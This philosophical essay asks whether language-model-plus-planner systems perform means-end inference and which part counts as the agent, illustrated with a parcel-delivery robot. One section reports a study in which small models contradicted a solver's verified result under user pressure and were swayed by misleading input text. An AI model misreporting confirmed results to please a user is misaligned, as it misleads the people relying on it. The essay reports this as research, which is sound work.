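Trott argues that we should credit the combined system separately from the model. A language model with a calculator will get more sums right than the same model without one. If we report the higher score as a fact about language models, someone may use the model alone as a mathematics tutor and get worse results. The distinction also matters for theories, because if a model needs an added memory system to do a task, its success doesn't show that training on language is sufficient for that task.

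Trott quotes the computational linguist Tal Linzen, who wrote that a system combining a language model with a Python interpreter is no longer a language model. Linzen suggested reserving the term for models trained only by self-supervision (predicting parts of their training data). That definition would exclude today's reasoning models, which are also trained with reinforcement learning, but his point about the interpreter doesn't depend on it.

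By this reasoning, the successes on the cocktail problems belonged to GPT-4 and the planner together. Crediting them jointly is a good rule for reporting results, but it doesn't establish that the inference belongs to the whole system. We could also refuse to credit the model on the grounds that the planner made the whole inference.

Mathematicians face a similar question about proofs that rely on computers. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. They reduced the problem to nearly two thousand cases and used a computer to check them, because checking them by hand would have taken far too long. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this proof meant relying on something like an experiment, because nobody could survey all its steps. Tyler Burge later compared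 relying on a computer's proof with relying on what other people tell us.

People usually say that Appel and Haken proved the four color theorem, although a computer carried out most of the steps. The computer only checked cases, while Appel and Haken knew why checking those cases would be enough. This suggests that credit for a proof goes to whoever understands why its steps together establish the result.

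A model that designs a delivery routine because it has worked out why the routine will always succeed is in a position somewhat like theirs. This isn't true of a model that only fills in a problem file, because it may not understand how the planner will use the facts. If credit depends on understanding how the parts fit together, it may be that no component of the basic pipeline deserves it.

### Steps without anyone who infers

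William James raised a general form of this worry in 1890. If we give each of twelve men one word of a sentence and stand them in a row, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. Similarly, one employee of a delivery company may know that a parcel is at the shop, and another may know that a van must be at a parcel's location to load it. If they never talk, the company has both premises, but nobody has concluded that the van must be at the shop to load the parcel.

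The pipeline is a better candidate for inference than the company, because its premises come together in the planner, which derives a plan from them. But it may not meet the taking condition, which requires that something take the premises to show how the means would serve the end. The planner has no understanding of what the trip to the shop is for, and a model that only translates can do so without considering it.

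*Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues that we have no reason to credit a group with cognitive capacities just because its members solve a problem better together than any of them could alone. In Hutchins's cockpit, we can credit the pilots instead. On the more demanding accounts, no part of the basic pipeline can be credited with the inference in this way, so if the whole doesn't make the inference, nothing in the pipeline does.

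A defender of the composite view can point out that the courier takes one thing to support another, even though no neuron in her brain does. So we can't rule this out for a whole system just because none of its parts does it. But we have separate evidence that the courier takes one thing to support another, since she can say why she is going to the shop and will change her mind if she hears that the parcel has moved.

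The pipeline could easily produce a similar explanation. If a user asked why the van goes to the shop first, most models could answer that the parcel is there. But that explanation might have nothing to do with how the system chose the route, just as a company spokesman can give good reasons for a decision he had no part in.

The model's response to a faulty plan would be better evidence. Suppose the planner returns the three-step plan that loads the parcel from across town. If the model passes this plan on to the customer, it isn't checking how the steps serve the delivery. But if it detects the problem, corrects the domain file and asks for a new plan, it is using its grasp of the delivery to control what the system selects. The model and the planner together would then have something close to taking.

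### Passing on the result

Once the planner has found a plan, the model often has to put it into words. Most studies of these systems measure how well models write the formal problem and assume that they do this last step correctly. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, tested the last step separately. They gave five small open models the result of a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. In the prompt, they explained how to read the result and said that an independent check had confirmed it. Each model had to report the result and state what it meant for the user's question.

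With neutral prompts, four of the models always reported the right answer, while Llama 3.1-8B reversed it in 4 cases out of 240. In a separate test, the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand, said that the opposite was probably true, and asked the model to double-check. The models contradicted the verified result at very different rates:

| Model | Contradicted the verified result under pressure |
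|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 23% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1-8B, the fifth model, tried to solve the problem again instead of reporting the result, and regularly ran out of time. Huang and Deng also found that misleading text in the models' input could often make them report the wrong conclusion.

The solver in this study answered yes-or-no questions and didn't make plans, and all five models were far weaker than today's best, so we can't infer much from the percentages about how often a current system would misreport a delivery. But the results show that a model can restate a result faithfully without being committed to it. Bratman thinks that an agent who has adopted a plan should keep it unless there is good reason to reconsider. A user's doubts may be a reason to check again, but hardly a reason to contradict an answer that an independent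 check has confirmed. DeepSeek-R1 had the opposite problem. It worked the answers out again itself, so it wasn't relying on the solver the way Otto relies on his notebook, which he trusts automatically.

Even gpt-oss, which never changed its answer under pressure from the user, may not have adopted any plan. An interpreter at a meeting can report a decision accurately, and refuse to change the wording under pressure, without intending to carry it out. A system adopts a plan only if something in the system acts on the plan or organizes further planning around it.

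Huang and Deng recommend computing the answer directly from the solver's result, without the model, whenever that result determines the answer. The delivery system can do something similar if a script sends the planner's steps straight to a robot. The model then can't misreport the plan, but it also has no part in adopting it. If the system adopts the plan at all, it does so through the script and the robot, which drives to the shop because that is the first step on the list.

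## What follows for which thing counts as an agent?

Suppose a robot van collects a parcel from a shop and takes it to the customer's home. The agent behind the delivery need not be whatever worked out the route, because people often act on plans that somebody else made.

### Leaving the route to somebody else

A woman wants to get to Lisbon for her sister's wedding. She doesn't know how to get there from her village, so she calls a travel agent, who sends her an itinerary with a bus, a flight to Madrid and another to Lisbon. When she follows it, she travels to Lisbon intentionally, even though she couldn't say why she is changing planes in Madrid rather than Paris.

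The traveller did make one means-end inference. She wanted to get to the wedding and believed that travel agents are good at finding routes, so she rang one. All five conditions hold. She would have done something else if she had only wanted to send a present or had heard that the agency had closed, and she can say why she called. The travel agent derived the route, but getting her to the wedding mattered to him only as a way of serving a customer.

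So an agent need not derive the means she uses. Even if this traveller's sister had arranged everything and sent her the itinerary, she would still board the bus as a way of getting to the wedding, because she trusts the itinerary. Her suitcase makes the same journey but is not an agent, because it takes no step of its own from an end to a means. Acting for an end seems to require some such step, however small.

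### Choosing to call a solver

A model with a planner among its tools, as in *SokoBench*, can be in the traveller's position. When a user asks for the parcel, the model could write a plan itself, ask the user a question or call the planner. If it calls the planner because planners are good at finding delivery plans, it has made the traveller's inference, even if it never considers any roads.

Calling the planner doesn't by itself show that the model selected it as a means to an end. The model might have learned to call the planner whenever a request mentions a delivery. We could test this by having the user ask only what colour the delivery van is, or by warning in the prompt that the planner can't handle deadlines when the parcel has one. A model that calls the planner only where it would help is selecting it because of the end and its information about the planner.

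In *LLM+P*, the model has no choice about how to find a plan, because Liu and colleagues chose the planner when they designed the system. Similarly, if a company requires employees to book every business trip through a travel desk, an assistant who fills in the desk's form for a colleague chooses neither the route nor the way of finding one.

Two systems could therefore use the same model and planner and produce the same files and plan, but the model would have made a means-end inference in only one of them. Even in that system, the model only decided how to find a plan, and the planner derived the route.

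### Is it the model, the chatbot or the conversation?

If we say that "the model" chose the planner, it is unclear what made the choice. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that people use "large language model" for both the bare model and the systems built around it, such as ChatGPT. According to the paper, the bare model only generates statistically likely sequences of words.

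Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against inferring, from the fact that training rewarded a model for predicting words, that predicting words is all it can do. They also describe a bold argument by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever for attributing mental states to models. According to this argument, we mean it literally when we say that language models answer questions, and answering makes sense only as something done with beliefs and intentions. So if we are justified in saying that a model answers, we are justified in saying that it has beliefs and intentions.

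If this argument works, a model that writes a PDDL file may intend to write it. But intending to write an accurate file is different from intending to get a parcel delivered, as the assistant at the travel desk shows. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the questions differently. Their question about representing the world is mainly about the model, and their question about being disposed to act is mainly about the chatbot built on it. They think models do represent the world, but find the evidence about action inconclusive.

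David Chalmers locates the agent in the conversation. According to the Simons Foundation's abstract for his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, users interact with "quasi-agents" that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. The prefix leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers considers four things a user might be talking to: the model, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of it, or a thread that can pass between pieces of hardware. Chalmers chooses virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation and compares them to the characters in the television series *Severance*, who have separate memories for work and home.

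Congdon thinks this search for a physical location fails. One argument for Chalmers's view, reported in *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, compares the quasi-agent to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may implement the cart, but the shopper still has one cart with particular items in it.

In the delivery pipeline, one call to the model writes the problem file, and another turns the finished plan into ordinary language. If the script makes these calls separately, with no shared memory, then on this view there may be two quasi-agents, neither of which handles the whole request. This odd result doesn't arise when a model calls the planner as a tool within a single conversation.

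### Characters

Users may also feel they are dealing with somebody in particular, such as a cheerful dispatcher who promises to look after their parcel. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that such characters plausibly have minds. They are responding to Jonathan Birch, who calls the lasting companion in a chatbot an illusion. Birch observes that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each process a different step of one conversation, with only the text connecting them.

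Keeling and Street reply that Birch is wrong about where the character is. They think it emerges between the user and the model as each tries to predict the other, so several models could sustain one character. They use Dennett's intentional stance to judge whether the character has a mind. Attributing mental states to it has to predict the conversation more efficiently than a lower-level description would.

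Not every character counts as an agent by this standard. Two people playing Dungeons & Dragons might act as a ruthless queen and a subservient bard. We could predict the game by giving the queen and the bard minds too, but Keeling and Street think the players' two minds explain it better than four would. They argue that a chatbot's character is different because we can't explain the conversation as well without giving the character a mind.

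That argument is weak when a user types one request and receives a four-step plan, because there is hardly any conversation to predict. The cheerful dispatcher is a better candidate if she keeps her promises, asks about delivery times and apologizes for delays. But if a script sends the steps to a robot without telling her, she doesn't control the van.

### Goals in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, describe language agents, in which a program repeatedly calls a language model and stores the system's goals in human-readable form. In their view, such a system functions as though it had beliefs and desires, and makes and updates plans based on them.

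The basic pipeline also has a readable goal, `(parcel-at parcel1 home)`, but stops using it once the planner finishes. A language agent for deliveries would keep the goal until the parcel arrived. If the robot reported that the van was stuck, the program would give the report to the model, which could write a new problem file and call the planner again. That is closer to having an end in Bratman's sense, because the goal persists and guides later planning.

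How a system uses a readable sentence determines whether that sentence is its goal, even when the sentence is in a file labelled "goals". A programmer could make the system store the opposite of every instruction and reverse it again before use. The file would then contain an instruction to keep the parcel away from the home while the system tried to deliver it there. To find out whether the sentence is a goal, we would have to change the file and see whether the system's behavior changes to match.

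### A group agent?

A composite system might be an agent in the way that a company can be. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the possibility of group agents in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Part of their case is that a group sometimes can't just adopt the majority view of its members on every question. Suppose three partners in a delivery company agree to promise delivery today only if the van is free and the road is open:

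| | Is the van free? | Is the road open? | Should we promise delivery today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each partner's are consistent. If the company settles the first two questions by vote and then accepts what the answers imply, it will promise delivery although most partners think it shouldn't. List and Pettit take this to show that a group's attitudes can differ from those of its members.

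In a similar case, DeepSeek worked out one plan in its reasoning trace, but the planner derived a different one from the premises in the files DeepSeek had written. The system returned the planner's plan, even though DeepSeek had already reached another conclusion. This is a good reason not to treat the system's output as the model's opinion.

It doesn't yet make the system an agent. List and Pettit require an agent to represent how things are and how it needs them to be, and to intervene when the two don't match. They think even a simple robot that sets fallen cylinders upright on a table can qualify. A delivery system that kept checking on the parcel might qualify too, but the basic pipeline does nothing when the van gets stuck. The robot is also a better comparison than the company, because a company's members are agents before they form a group, while a planner and a script probably aren't.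 The composite system may therefore be an ordinary agent with parts.

Finally, there may be no agent besides the people involved. *Transforming Agency* (2024) describes a language model as a "language automaton" and observes that people readily project a conversational partner onto sufficiently coherent text. Treating only the people as agents seems the most natural reading of the basic pipeline. The user wants the parcel and asks for it, the designers chose the planner, and the software is equipment. This reading is less natural for a system that keeps a goal, chooses its tools and tries again when a delivery fails.

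### An experiment for finding agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a testable definition of an agent as something that would change how it chooses its actions if those actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it reaches the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The chance of getting the cheese by choosing right is

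*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and by choosing left it is 0.30. If somebody changes *q* to 0.1, the two chances swap. A mouse that has learned of the change, perhaps over many trials, will now go left.

Many things respond to changes in the world without being agents, so Kenton and colleagues also test whether a thing still responds when its output is cut off from its effects. If the mouse knew that its choice no longer affected where it ended up, it would have no reason to switch sides when the cheese moved. A sundial's shadow would move with the sun even if nobody ever read the time from it, so the shadow's movement isn't a decision.

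We can try this on the delivery system by closing the road between the shop and the home. Driving along it no longer gets the van home, so one of the actions has a different effect. Suppose that the model translates correctly and receives no reports from the robot:

| Where the closure appears | Model's problem file | Planner's plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the world | Still lists the road | Four steps | The van reaches the closed road and stops |
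| In the world and in the description given to the model | Leaves out the road | Five steps, back through the depot | The parcel arrives |
| Only in the file, because somebody edits it after the model has written it | Unchanged before the edit | Five steps, back through the depot | The parcel arrives after an unnecessary detour |

If the road closes but neither component is told, neither one's output changes. This doesn't count against either of them, because a courier who hadn't heard about the closure would also drive up to the barrier. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes that a system can take into account from those made after it has settled on what to do.

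When the description mentions the closure, both outputs change. But a model that merely copies the facts, like a typist, would leave the road out even if it knew nobody would use the file. Its response would fail the further test, so writing the file wouldn't be a decision about how to get the parcel home. The model might still be pursuing another end, such as giving the user an accurate file.

The planner passes the test for the world its input describes but fails it for the real parcel. If driving had no effect in the domain file, removing the road would not change the planner's output, because it would find no plan either way. But if we disconnected the robot without changing the file, the planner would still respond to the closure by returning the five-step plan. The planner adapts to what actions do in the file, and the model and the robot connect the file to the real road.

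The short Python function for deliveries gives a different result. It takes no list of roads, so it would send the van along the closed road whatever the user said. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat with the same limitation. An existing thermostat would not adapt if the heater were made to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. Similarly, the delivery function might count only together with the model that wrote it, if the model would have written a different function for a town with missing roads.

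### One agent or two?

The answer also depends on how finely we describe the system. Kenton and colleagues analyze an actor-critic system, a common design in which a critic estimates how good each action would be and an actor chooses the action with the best estimate. This system can be described accurately at two levels of detail. In the detailed description, both parts are agents. The actor aims to follow the critic's estimates, and the critic aims to predict rewards accurately. In the coarser description, which leaves out the critic's estimates, there is a single agent that aims for the reward.

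A mixed description, which treats only the critic as an agent, wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world, when the actor and critic together are. An engineer who studied only the planner could make the same mistake about a delivery robot. The planner's output doesn't depend on what happens to real parcels, but the whole system's behavior might.

The causal test has trouble with separate agents that share a goal. When Kenton and colleagues applied it to a person and a robot that helps her, it assigned all the decisions to one agent, which they regard as an error. A user, a model and a planner working towards the same delivery would raise the same problem, so the test can't determine whether the model and the planner form one agent.

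### Tests, faults and replacement parts

In practice, what each part contributed often matters more than which thing is the agent. Suppose two models each have access to a planner, and each system delivers 50 of 100 parcels. The first model always calls the planner, but half of its input files are faulty. The second can write a good file every time, but it calls the planner for only half of the deliveries, and its own plans for the rest fail. The second model could have delivered all 100 parcels by always calling the planner.

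Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, have a measure that separates such cases. In slightly simplified notation, it is

GD = (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (*R*\* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)

where *R* is the model's average performance, *R*<sub>0</sub> is what random actions would achieve, and *R*\* is what the model would achieve by making full use of its abilities. If random actions never deliver a parcel, the first model scores 50/50, or 1, and the second scores 50/100, or 0.5.

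Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from early 2025 or earlier on tasks such as building the tallest tower from blocks of uncertain height. Most models were reasonably good at estimating a block's height when that was their only task, but much worse when it was part of a larger one. They often took too few measurements, though they could have taken more. A model might similarly fail to use a planner that would have helped. Testing a fixed pipeline can't reveal this failure, because the script always calls the planner.

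The difference also matters for blame. The traveller isn't at fault if the travel agent books an impossible connection, but she is if she gave him the wrong date. If an unannounced strike cancels her flight, perhaps neither of them is at fault. In the delivery system, a missing road may be the model's error, a missing precondition may come from the expert who wrote the domain file, and a needlessly long plan may result from the planner's settings.

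The people who could have prevented a failure are responsible for it, whichever part was faulty. They might be the designers who let the robot start without simulating the plan, or a user who knew about the closed road and didn't mention it. A planner can't compensate a customer, and it would be strange to resent a planner. Letting the model choose its tools adds another possible source of failure, but it doesn't excuse the designers who gave it that choice. Even the traveller shares some of the blame if she chose a travel agent she knew was careless.

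Accountability also requires an agent that persists over time. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that systems built on language models struggle to meet the basic conditions for being the same agent over time. The underlying model keeps no record between calls, may answer the same question differently each time, and can change its answers substantially in response to small changes in wording. If the agent is a quasi-agent tied to one conversation, it may no longer exist when the customer complains.

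The candidates also differ in what they can survive. The table extends each view to the delivery system:

| Candidate | Somebody replaces the planner | Somebody replaces the model but keeps all the records | The user starts a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same agent with a new tool | New agent | Same agent |
| Quasi-agent in a conversation | Same agent | Unclear | New agent |
| Character | Same agent, if it behaves as before | Same agent, if it behaves as before | Probably a new agent |
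| Language agent | Same agent | Arguably the same, since its goals carry over | Same agent, if its goals carry over |
| Composite system | Same agent with a new part | Arguably the same, as when a company replaces a manager | Same agent |
| User and designers | Same people | Same people | Same people |

On every view, then, the system can change planners and remain the same agent, just as the traveller can change travel agents and remain the same person. The new planner may find a different route, and a bad one may make the system much less capable. But if the planner were the agent, or were what made the system the particular agent it is, replacing it should result in a different agent.

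### Analysis without initiative

One explanation for why the planner matters so little here is that working out what to do differs from setting out to do it. The travel agent does the analysis and the traveller acts on it. On this view, an agent has to initiate action, so rational analysis isn't enough to make something an agent, however good it is. Millière and Buckner draw a similar contrast in discussing work by Leonard Dung. They conclude that systems built on language models are more like "passive tools than self-initiating actors", partly because these systems need outside prompts and have little direct effect on the physical world.

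The view fits the planner well, but waiting for a prompt is poor evidence against agency. A courier who sets off only when a dispatcher calls is still an agent. Starting unprompted doesn't make something an agent either, since a timer could run the delivery pipeline every morning. Agency depends on whether the system starts something because doing so would serve an end, and that requires some analysis. Even the traveller had to work out that ringing somebody would help.

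Whoever works out the options can also end up making the choice. If a traveller always books the first route on the travel agent's list, the agent decides how she travels by choosing which route to put first, though she still decides whether to go. A model that calls a planner and accepts any plan it returns is in the traveller's position, while one that checks the plan and rejects it if it is useless has more control over the means.

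### Does agency come in degrees?

These differences make it natural to say that some systems are more agentic than others. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, says a system has agency "to the extent that" it adapts robustly across a range of environments to achieve coherent goals. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, divides the scale into stages. She calls current reasoning models "emergent agents" if they preserve themselves and respond to reasons to some extent, and reserves genuine agency for future systems with more continuity and stable personalities.

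Some features of agents come in degrees. A delivery system that copes with closed roads, missing parcels and broken vans adapts more robustly than one that copes only with closed roads, and a system can keep its goal for a minute or a month. But these features don't always increase together. A planner responds very reliably to changes in its file and to nothing else, whereas a language model can respond to almost anything, including, as Ward points out, irrelevant features of the prompt. There is no obvious way to say which is more of an agent overall, and if agency has several dimensions, as Dung proposes, we don't have to choose.

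A high score for one feature can also mislead. Everitt and colleagues measure goal-directedness by comparing a system's performance with what its own abilities allow, so a thermostat that did everything it could would presumably score 1. They call goal-directedness "a key agentic property", which is a weaker claim than saying it measures agency.

A scale of agency also doesn't determine which thing to measure. The model alone might score low, and the model together with its planner and stored goals might score higher, but neither score would show that the other thing isn't an agent. We can still ask a more definite question about a particular delivery: did anything in the system take a step because that step would get the parcel home? A model that calls the planner for that reason took such a step, even if it has little agency otherwise. In the fixed pipeline, if the model only fills in the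 file, the clearest case of such a step is the user's decision to ask.
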